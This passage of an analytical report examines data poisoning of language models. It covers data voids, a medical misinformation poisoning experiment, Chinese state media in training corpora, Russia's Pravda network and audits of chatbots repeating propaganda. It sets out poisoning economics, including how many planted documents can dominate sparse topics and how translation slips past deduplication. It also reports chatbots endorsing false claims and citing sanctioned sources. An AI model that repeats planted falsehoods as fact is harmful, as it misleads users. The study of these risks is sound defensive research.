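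| 50 | 0.005% | 50% | 0.0000005% |
| 450 | 0.045% | 90% | 0.0000045% |
| 1 million | 50% | 99.995% | 0.01% |

Controlling half of the crowded topic takes 20,000 times as many documents that survive curation as controlling half of the empty one. If only 4% of the outsider's pages survived, as on the typical well-covered host in Ostendorff's study, the outsider would need about 11,000 collected pages to end up with 450 documents and 25 million to end up with 1 million.

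Choosing a topic with less honest text probably stops reducing the number of documents an outsider needs at some point, because a model also has to see a claim often enough to learn it. The gibberish backdoor needed about 250 documents, although no honest text competed with its trigger. If a false claim also needed 250, an outsider aiming for 90% of a topic would need 250 documents whether the topic had 27 honest ones or none. The outsider has to meet both the target share and the minimum count, and the minimum for false claims may be very different from 250.

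Empty topics are also cheap to dominate because few people ask about them. When Golebiewski and boyd checked how often people had searched Bing for Harrold-Oklaunion in February 2018, they found a handful of queries, probably their own. Suppose users ask ten questions for every honest document on a topic, and a model gives the planted answer in proportion to the planted share of documents. With 450 planted documents, the model would give the planted answer to about 4,500 of the 10 million questions on the crowded topic and 450 of the 500 on the empty one. The outsider would therefore influence ten times as many answers by targeting the crowded topic.

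The second assumption overstates how often a chatbot would repeat the outsider's claim on the crowded topic. A chatbot that tends to give the likeliest answer would almost never repeat a claim found in 0.045% of the documents, and would nearly always repeat one found in 90%. An outsider may also want to reach only a few people, such as one company's customers. So voids are attractive mainly where a small audience is enough, or where many people ask about something that few honest pages cover.

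### Two thousand articles about vaccines

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested an attack on a single subject. Within 24 hours, they generated 150,000 medical articles containing misinformation, and they planted some of them in the Pile, which also includes medical papers from PubMed. The main result, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, was that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles this required cost $5 to generate.

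The 4.8% effect is modest whether it is in percentage points or relative to the clean model's rate. The dose of 1 million tokens (0.001% of the total) matches the lowest dose that clearly produced gibberish after post-training in the earlier experiments.

The $5 pays only for writing the articles, which the researchers put straight into the training data. At a 4% pass rate, 50,000 articles would have to be collected for 2,000 to survive. Writing that many at the same price would cost $125, not including the cost of websites or of getting crawlers to visit them.

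Vaccines are also far from a data void, especially in a corpus that includes PubMed. If 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens were about vaccines (an invented figure), the planted articles would make up only 1% of the text on that topic. The experiment is therefore evidence that poison can shift a model's answers without dominating a topic, but it doesn't measure how much less poison an outsider would need on a topic with almost no existing text.

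The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the open-source benchmarks that developers commonly use for medical models. A benchmark can reveal a planted falsehood only if one of its questions touches on it, which is less likely when the subject is narrow.

Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers instead. Their tool compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, such as which drug treats which disease. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, the tool caught 91.9% of the harmful content and can run on consumer hardware with any model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. The method suits medicine because experts already maintain databases of medical facts, but a subject with few honest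 web pages is unlikely to have a good database.

### State media in Chinese-language data

Some governments already supply a large part of the text on certain topics. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for Chinese state material in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus that combines mC4 with four other web-text collections. CulturaX has 189.5 million Chinese-language documents.

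According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a companion page to the study, the researchers split each document into five-word sequences and compared these with state-scripted news articles and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. They counted a document as a match if its similarity score reached 0.2, where 1 would mean the same mix of sequences. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention plenums, the meetings of the party's Central Committee, 24% matched. A document can score 0.2 and still contain a lot of other text, so some matches may be independent pages that quote an official statement.

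Counting by website gives a much lower figure. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for pages from 1,183 web addresses belonging to state and public broadcasters, newspapers and agencies. These outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The two results are roughly consistent. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, only about 12% of the matches in CulturaX came from known government or news domains, and 12% of 1.64% is 0.2%. Most of the official wording reached the corpus through other sites that had republished it, so blocking the official domains would miss most of it.

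Waight and colleagues also tested whether commercial models had learned this material. They gave the models the first half of distinctive official phrases, and the models completed them 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, repeated the test with newer models and reported substantially higher rates on his website, solomonmg. The newer models' corpora may contain more copies of the phrases, or the models may need fewer repetitions to remember a phrase, which would reduce the number of documents an outsider has to plant.

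*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* tested whether such text changes answers by continuing the pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on scripted news, other state-controlled news, or general web text from CulturaX. The test questions were in Chinese and covered China's leaders, institutions and politics. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in about 80% of comparisons with the original model, where 50% would mean no difference. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect.

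The 6,400 articles are equal to only about 0.2% of the number of matching documents in CulturaX. However, the model trained on them in one block at the end of pretraining, with no other web text mixed in. In an ordinary corpus they would be scattered among many millions of other pages, so the 80% figure probably overstates the effect they would have there.

The researchers couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. If Chinese state media influence a model, the influence should be stronger in Chinese. Nine human raters, who didn't know which answer came from which language, judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions unrelated to China, the rate was no different from chance.

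They then extended the comparison to 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere, using about 135 political questions per country. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to a government in its own language. In Messing's rerun with newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. The rerun left out questions that a model refused to answer, which were a third of the total for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Cross-National Audit*. The method also misses bias that is equally strong in both languages. Messing found that, of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

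The 37-country result is only a correlation, and Margaret Roberts, another member of the team, says the findings are not evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind. The result therefore doesn't show data poisoning, which is deliberate, but it illustrates an advantage that states have over other outsiders. An ordinary outsider can only raise *p* in the topic formula, by publishing, while a government that controls the press can also lower *c* by censoring everyone else.

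### Who is left when independent publishers opt out

Publishers who block crawlers also lower *c*. Li, Haider and colleagues divided state-funded outlets into those with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and those under government control, such as Russia's RT. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in FineWeb's English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last jump, from about 60%, began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and the number from controlled outlets changed much less. The researchers attribute the drop to independent publishers opting out of crawling.

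The 93% is a share of a small category, since state media, controlled or not, made up just 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% of the English text to 0.18%. The researchers also applied the 2025 labels to every year, and those labels class the American agency that runs Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share of state media rises from 33% to 82%.

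They then compared what Russian-controlled and Ukrainian-controlled outlets had published. In English, the Russian outlets had published 215,984 articles and the Ukrainian outlets 4,066. A program extracted individual factual statements from the articles and grouped them into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained only statements from Russian outlets. On most topics about Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the statements. The balance was much closer in the two countries' own languages, where Russian outlets supplied 64.6% of the statements on the 2014 referendum and Ukrainian outlets supplied 68.1% of those on the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars.

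Those percentages compare only the two governments. Private newspapers, Wikipedia and universities have published a great deal in English about Crimea, so Russia's share of all English text on the subject must be far below 95%. On a subject that only the two governments covered, the figures would be close to the real topic share.

### Small languages

A small language is a data void on many subjects at once. Li, Haider and colleagues counted how many of the FineWeb-2 pages in each language came from state media. The last column is the product of their two figures.

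| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |

In Russian, where there is much more other text, state media supplied 1.0% of pages, even though Russia's outlets had more pages in FineWeb-2 than any other country's. A high share isn't necessarily harmful. The Māori and Norwegian pages come from independent public broadcasters, and without them the models would have less text to learn from. The counts go by website, so they omit copies republished on other sites, which made up most of the official text in Chinese.

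Token counts are the easiest way to see how little text an outsider would need. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) list how much text they collected for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. The table adds 1 million planted tokens, the same amount as in the vaccine experiment, to the counts for four of these languages.

| Language | Tokens collected | Share held by 1 million planted tokens | Planted tokens needed for 10% |
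|---|---|---|---|
| Latgalian (eastern Latvia) | about 10 million | 9% | 1.1 million |
| Irish | 300 million | 0.3% | 33 million |
| Latvian | 9.8 billion | 0.01% | 1.1 billion |
| English | 397.4 billion | 0.00025% | 44 billion |

These are shares of all the text in the language. Far fewer than 1 million tokens would outweigh the rest of the Latgalian text on any one subject. Measures that help small languages can also magnify planted text. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated the text of under-represented languages up to 2.5 times, and they sampled the languages as evenly as they could in the first and last phases of training. Any text planted in Latgalian would have been boosted in the same way.

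Small languages are also the clearest case of many people asking about things that few pages cover. Bergmanis and colleagues count nearly 170 million Europeans whose first language existing models represent only partially or poorly. Speakers can ask in English or Russian instead, and a model may carry over what it has learned in one language to another. In the Llama 2 experiment, Chinese state media also shifted answers in other languages, most of all in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese. Such transfer could dilute a falsehood planted in a small language, or bring one in from a larger neighbouring language.

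### Filling a void

New honest coverage reduces the planted share even if nobody finds the planted pages. If journalists wrote 1,000 articles on the nearly empty topic in the first table, the outsider's 450 documents would fall from 90% of the documents on that topic to 30%. Golebiewski and boyd describe this happening in search. The white supremacist who murdered nine people at a Charleston church in 2015 named in his manifesto the search phrase that had led him to racist websites. Reporters wrote about the phrase, and its search results became more varied. White nationalists then moved to a new phrase that few others were using.

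Coverage that corrects a claim can also spread it. *Vice* and the fact-checking site Snopes published articles denying that the Sutherland Springs gunman belonged to antifa, and Golebiewski and boyd warn that in a data void even such headlines can help spread a rumour. The formula counts a denial as an honest document, but a model trained on it also learns that people mention the gunman and antifa together. New articles also help only models trained after they appear.

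Golebiewski and boyd doubt that removing bad pages works for search engines, because new ones can easily replace them when there is nothing better to show. A developer is in a stronger position, since nobody can add pages to a finished corpus. But filtering by topic also removes honest documents. Bergmanis and colleagues blocked websites known for Russian propaganda and still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in their Russian text. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the total. Deleting them lowers both *p* and *c*, so propaganda in a later dataset would have few competing documents in Russian. It also removes Russian-language writing by independent historians and by LGBT people.

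Targeting a single topic shouldn't make it cheaper to plant a false claim that contradicts well-known facts, but it isn't obvious which documents belong to the topic. NYU Langone mentions that Alber and colleagues fabricated a study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Hardly any honest page discusses that exact idea, because no surgeon needs to be told it's unsafe, so the topic is almost empty unless we also count everything ever written about anaesthesia in surgery.

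Which count is right depends on whether the related things a model has learned affect whether it adopts a new claim. The vaccine result and the results in *Layer of Truth* suggest that a large body of accurate text gives incomplete protection. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant the same number of false documents in several corpora that differ only in how many accurate documents they contain on that subject, which none of these experiments did.

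## The Pravda network: the documentary record of a state-aligned publishing operation

Russia's official outlets also reach the web through sites that copy them. The largest known group is the Pravda network, which takes articles from Russian state media and posts from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them by machine and republishes them around the world. The name is Russian for "truth", and the network is not connected to the news outlets called Pravda. CheckFirst, a Finnish company, has tracked the network since early 2025. Its *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) reports that the network had published just over 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages by 28 October 2026. Investigators have documented much more about who built the sites than about why they were built.

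### The builder and the unknown client

VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites built in three waves. The first 147, begun in 2013, were local news portals for places in Russia and Ukraine, and many mixed harmless reports on sport and festivals with state news. Another 41, aimed mostly at Ukrainian towns, followed in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion and openly supported the war. In June 2023, five more sites began publishing for readers in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking countries.

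Within weeks of being exposed, the network had grown considerably in the European Union, according to *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* from EDMO, a European fact-checking body. The operators then moved most of the sites to subdomains of a single domain. By early 2025 they had 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, with pages in small languages such as Welsh and Basque, according to *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A site for the United States appeared the day before the 2024 presidential election.

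Strong evidence indicates that TigerWeb, a web company in Simferopol, Crimea, built the sites. Archived copies of early portals list TigerWeb as their developer, and some show an email address belonging to its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. DFRLab and CheckFirst later found that TigerWeb's website had shared a server and an advertising account with several of the portals. The EU sanctioned the company and Shevchenko in July 2025.

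Nobody has established who pays TigerWeb. In the second part of *Portal Kombat* (2024), VIGINUM suggests that TigerWeb may be a contractor for an operator it couldn't identify. Shevchenko worked in 2015 and 2016 for an enterprise under Crimea's Russian-backed government, and the sites share technical features with Inforos, a network that the United States says Russian military intelligence runs. VIGINUM says it can't confirm a direct link between the sites and Inforos. "State-aligned" is therefore a safer description of the network than "state-run".

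There also seems to be no published estimate of what the network costs to run, though Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, calls the network "well-funded".

### Tracing the 3.6 million

The number that most coverage repeats is 3.6 million articles in 2024. It comes from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), in which the American nonprofit made an estimate and did not count 2024 at all. Its researchers picked 10 of the network's 97 sites at random and counted what each one published during a 48-hour period in January or February 2025. The average was 213.4 articles, so

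213.4 × 97 ≈ 20,700 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.8 million a year.

The report prints 20,273, which is what 95 sites would give, and rounds the annual figure to "more than 3.6 million".

Ten sites are a weak basis for this calculation because their output was uneven. The quietest published three articles and the busiest, in Serbian, published 1,112, more than half of the sample. Without the Serbian site, the same method gives about 2 million articles a year. The sample also happened to miss the American site, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten combined. The researchers therefore thought their estimate was probably too low.

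News coverage then reported an annual rate measured in early 2025 as a count for 2024. Meduza's summary of a March 2025 NewsGuard report says the network published 3.6 million articles "last year". Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* gives the period as "2024 alone" and adds that the ten largest AI models had incorporated the articles. The American Sunlight Project's own announcement was more careful, giving a rate of at least 3 million a year.

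DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, the first count taken from the sites themselves, reported a cumulative total of 3.7 million articles from 2023 to April 2025. CheckFirst has since rebuilt the collection, recovering missed articles and removing likely duplicates. The first row below is CheckFirst's total minus the other two rows.

| Period | Articles | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
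| June 2023 to December 2024 | about 3.0 million | about 5,400 |
| 2025 | 6.8 million | about 18,600 |
| 1 January to 28 October 2026 | 5.2 million | about 17,300 |

The figure of 3.6 million articles is too high for 2024, since the network published only about 3.0 million in that year and the second half of 2023 combined. It was too low by almost half as a forecast for 2025. Output more than tripled between the first two periods, then levelled off and may have dipped slightly in 2026.

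Site counts vary for more mundane reasons. The American Sunlight Project found 182 addresses that led to 97 distinct sites, because the operators kept redirecting old addresses to new ones. NewsGuard counted 150 sites, including about 40 Russian-language sites named after regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A later DFRLab report mentions more than eighty languages, which is hard to reconcile with CheckFirst's count of 47 and may have confused languages with countries and regions.

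### Copies of copies, with few readers

The sites publish around the clock, and none of their content is original. In the April 2025 data, the five most-cited news organisations, led by the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, accounted for about 437,000 articles, or 12% of the total. One French-language Telegram channel was the source of another 53,600, almost as many as the state broadcaster RT. No editor corrects the translation software's mistakes. For example, VIGINUM found a French article that called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column".

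The website of a Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment reported that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister in a call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". On 3 February 2026, nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites posted the story in several languages, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concludes that it probably never happened.

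Few people read the sites directly. VIGINUM put the average for the five Western sites at about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, which is low for a news site. The newer sites draw far fewer. The American one received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. If it had published that month at its rate a few weeks later, it would have put out more than fifty articles per visit. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Its 12 working accounts on X had between 18 and 57 followers each, and those followers included the network's other X accounts.

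Links from other websites bring the material to more readers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* identifies pages on 919 sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. Just over 80% of the citations reviewed treated the network as a credible source.

Wikipedia editors have also cited the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions. Almost four-fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and most led to the older regional sites, especially the one for Crimea. DFRLab sees signs of a strategy in this, but editors looking for local news would produce much the same pattern. The Ukrainian pages also include accounts of Russian military losses, which a Russian campaign would have little reason to promote. On X, users had cited the network in 153 Community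 Notes (corrections that users attach to posts), mostly to debunk it.

These links have a limited direct effect on training because a Wikipedia snapshot contains the editor's sentence and the source's address, but not the source's text. The links might still help indirectly, since Common Crawl takes more pages from well-linked domains.

### Evidence of intent

In the same February 2025 report, the American Sunlight Project introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda in bulk so that AI models absorb and repeat it. The researchers judged that the network was most likely aimed at automated systems, because its sites have no search function, their pages often load badly, and nobody seems to be trying to win readers. RT, by contrast, runs polished sites for people. The researchers also cited the timing, since they date the network's creation to February 2023, three months after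 the release of ChatGPT.

The timing argument is weak. VIGINUM's records show that the German site's domain was registered in February 2023 and stayed inactive until June. By then TigerWeb's founder had been building automated news portals for a decade. In November 2018, four years before ChatGPT, he or his company registered 30 of them within a few minutes. The Western sites look like the same product with translation added.

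Low readership and clumsy design do fit LLM grooming, but they also fit at least four other explanations, and several could be true together:

- **Search ranking.** TigerWeb sells search optimisation. VIGINUM found that the French site didn't appear among the first results for broad searches about the war but could come top for narrow ones about current events. That is a way of exploiting data voids in search, with no AI involved.
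- **Getting round bans.** All five of the news organisations the network cites most are under EU restrictions or have staff or executives who are, and RT is blocked in much of the EU. Republishing puts their articles back within reach.
- **Advertising money.** TigerWeb's website shared a Google advertising code with 14 news sites, which suggests that some early portals were meant to earn money.
- **Pleasing a sponsor.** If TigerWeb is a contractor, it may be paid for output, and article counts look impressive in a report whether or not anyone reads the articles. No document showing such reports has come to light.

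The American Sunlight Project lists two further motives: saturating the web so that people and other publishers come across the material, and repeating claims so that they feel true. It says both are compatible with LLM grooming.

Statements by the people involved would be better evidence, but there are hardly any. Shevchenko and TigerWeb seem to have made no published remarks about AI models. People usually quote John Mark Dougan instead, an American living in Moscow. The Decoder, citing NewsGuard, reports that he told a conference there that "the more diverse this information is, the more it influences the training". His remark shows that someone in pro-Kremlin circles had the idea of influencing AI training, but it is poor evidence of what the Pravda network is for, because the investigations contain no claim that he runs it.

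A different Russian operator, the Social Design Agency, is much better documented. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks that would influence search traffic and AI chatbots. One plan called for about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). At least three reference sites for Armenia went online before the hosting company blocked them.

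The leak makes it more plausible that whoever pays for the Pravda network is also thinking about AI, at least by now, but it doesn't connect the two operations. DFRLab writes that the network is "almost certainly" intended to shape the answers of language models, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### What reached Common Crawl

Crawlers collect pages regardless of a site's purpose. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl for the network's main English-language site and found 37 pages in the whole archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the domain's rising value to the crawler and partly to how the site presents a directory of its pages to crawlers.

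Even if a single crawl of 2 billion pages held all 40,000 of those pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. They are also a small share of the 2.4 million articles the site had published by October 2026. This is consistent with Common Crawl's limits on pages per domain, beyond which publishing more articles doesn't get more of them into a crawl.

DFRLab expects this concentration of propaganda to "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is doubtful for English because there is so much competing text. At the 4% pass rate that Ostendorff's study found for ordinary hosts, 1,600 of the pages would get through a developer's filters and into the corpus. Li, Haider and colleagues found 215,984 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets in FineWeb, so the network would add less than 1% to what Russia's official media already supply. Even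 if every page passed the filters, it would add less than a fifth.

DFRLab also cites the 250-document finding, but that was for a backdoor, which a collection of assorted news stories wouldn't produce.

The risk may be greater in languages other than English. DFRLab's count covers only the English site, which accounts for about a sixth of the network's articles. A few thousand surviving pages could be a noticeable share of the Welsh or Basque text about Ukraine. Nobody seems to have published a count for those languages, or for any finished corpus such as FineWeb or Dolma 3.

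DFRLab looked for traces of propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab tested it on other propaganda. The test therefore can't settle whether any model has learned from Pravda.

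| Material | Pages in Common Crawl | Could the model continue it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article alleging American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites | Stored pages had no article text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release | Stored | Almost word for word |

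The two successes are good evidence that Meta trained on those texts, but not that the texts came through Common Crawl, because other sites republish RT's articles and press releases. The failures are harder to interpret. DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result to show that archived pages aren't necessarily used in training. That is true, but a model usually recites only text it has seen many times, so it could have trained on those pages once and still failed the test.

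### What copied articles meet in a curation pipeline

Deduplication is the obvious obstacle for a network that republishes copied articles. A pipeline that compares documents across the whole corpus would keep only one copy of a TASS report that the network republishes in Russian, and only one copy of an English translation that appears on dozens of its sites. The American Sunlight Project found that such repetition across sites was common, but its researchers weren't sure whether developers remove the duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues did remove them for Dolma 3.

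Translation gets some repeated stories past deduplication, because a Telegram post translated from Russian into Estonian, for example, has no earlier Estonian copy to match. One story in 47 languages can therefore count as 47 different documents. The language filter for an English-only corpus would discard 46 of them, but a multilingual corpus might keep them all. The number of distinct texts among the 15 million articles is unknown but probably much lower.

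Length filters would catch some of the rest, since many of the articles are little more than a Telegram post. Quality classifiers might also give clumsy translations lower scores.

A developer who knows about the network can block it. Bergmanis and colleagues cite DFRLab's findings on the Pravda network as a reason for the propaganda blocklists they used for TildeOpen, so the lists presumably included its sites, although the paper doesn't name any. They also removed sources with more than four subdomains because these are usually spam. If that rule counts all the subdomains of one domain, it would have excluded a network with 140 of them even if nobody had recognised it as propaganda.

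Blocking the sites does much less to keep out their claims. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026, in *SWARM*) tested this on search results from January 2024 for twenty pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 18% supported the narrative in question. A blocklist merged from four public lists of propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model did better, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every supporting page with no false alarms. Even the human coders agreed only moderately, so a filter that judges content would remove some legitimate reporting along with the propaganda.

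### Comparable operations

Few other state operations aimed at AI models are as well documented as the Pravda network. Glassbridge, which Google's threat analysts described in 2024, is a group of Chinese public-relations firms that republish state media under other names. Its articles load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, so Common Crawl's archive holds empty pages. Nothing in DFRLab's account suggests that Glassbridge's operators were thinking about training data.

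The clearest case of intent outside Russia is Israeli. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, reports that an Israel-funded think tank publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to find. Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, repeats Politico's figure of at least $100 million for all of Israel's work to influence opinion in the United States since 2023. Neither article gives the cost of the think tank. Gault describes an effort to influence what chatbots find when they search, so the essays could succeed without ever entering a training corpus.

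## Audits of chatbots: is planted material repeated, and does it come from training or from search?

Anyone can test whether a chatbot repeats a false story by asking about it, without knowing anything about the training data. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Later audits of state propaganda have produced figures from 4% to 71%. Most of that variation comes from how the auditors chose their questions and what they counted. Few of the audits can show whether a false claim came from training or from a live search.

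### What the auditors asked and counted

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested NewsGuard's claim in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, using four instances of each chatbot in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched stories found only on pro-Kremlin sites.

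In *Talking points*, an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. The British think tank Demos based its audit on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and American sanctions, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The Demos audit collected 3,000 answers, according to *AI Manipulation* by Miller (2026), who led it.

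In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent false stories. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), covers subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), comes from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga and concerns Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

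| Audit | Answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 from four chatbots | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same 416 | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, for ISD | 300 from four chatbots | Citing a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | 3,000 from five models | Endorsing the group's claims or treating them as a legitimate side of a debate | 16.6% |
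| NPR, with NewsGuard | 180 from six chatbots | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| GDI | 128 from each of two models | Repeating a false or contested claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 from four assistants | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

In every audit in the table, the chatbots either had web access or supplied links, so live search could have shaped any of their answers.

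Reporters Without Borders ran a different kind of test in June and August 2026, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Its testers explicitly asked chatbots for material from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has blocked. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so only after repeated requests, and Meta AI refused. The result is useful for enforcing sanctions, but it isn't evidence about planted material, because a user who asks for RT's headlines knows where they come from.

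### Why the rates differ so much

GDI found the highest rates because it deliberately chose subjects on which chatbots are weakest. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI considers the claim false, but it had no mainstream coverage, since news organisations seldom report that a village has not been captured. One answer from Mistral Large presented the capture as fact.

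The same effect appears within a single audit. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, 20 of the 160 answers to the five narrowest questions cited a Pravda site, while none of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims did. Rates like GDI's fairly measure how chatbots behave on such subjects, but they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter propaganda.

The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. ISD asked about each topic with neutral, biased and "malicious" wording. On recruitment, for example, the neutral question was whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers, and the malicious one was a request for examples of Ukraine forcibly conscripting men off the street. Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones and 24% to malicious ones.

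NewsGuard's questions seem to have leaned the same way. *Haversack of RAG*, a flyingpenguin blog post critical of these audits, recounts that NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss reporters that it had written prompts containing the falsehood, so that a chatbot only had to agree. Auditors are right to include some leading questions, because people do ask them, but a single rate for neutral and leading questions combined depends on the proportion of each. Google made a similar complaint about the NPR test, calling its queries "rare".

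The largest differences come from what auditors count as a failure. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 34 of 416 answers, but only four used the links to support a false claim. Ten said that reports of the story conflicted, and nearly all the rest called it unverified or connected it with disinformation outlets. The failure rate is therefore 8% if citing Pravda counts as a failure and 1% if only relying on it does.

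GDI's figures also shrink when all answers are counted. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. As a share of all answers, that is about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for counting false claims that chatbots repeated together with claims that they flagged as disinformation. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, 152 of 570 answers from ten chatbots contained the false story and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Counting the 29 raises the rate from 27% to 32%. If the later audit had a similar mix, this way of counting would explain only a small part of the gap between 33% and 5%, and the choice of questions probably explains more.

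Some answers with caveats should still count as repetition, though. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count this as a debunking. Demos put 30.9% of the answers it examined in a middle group that discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions.

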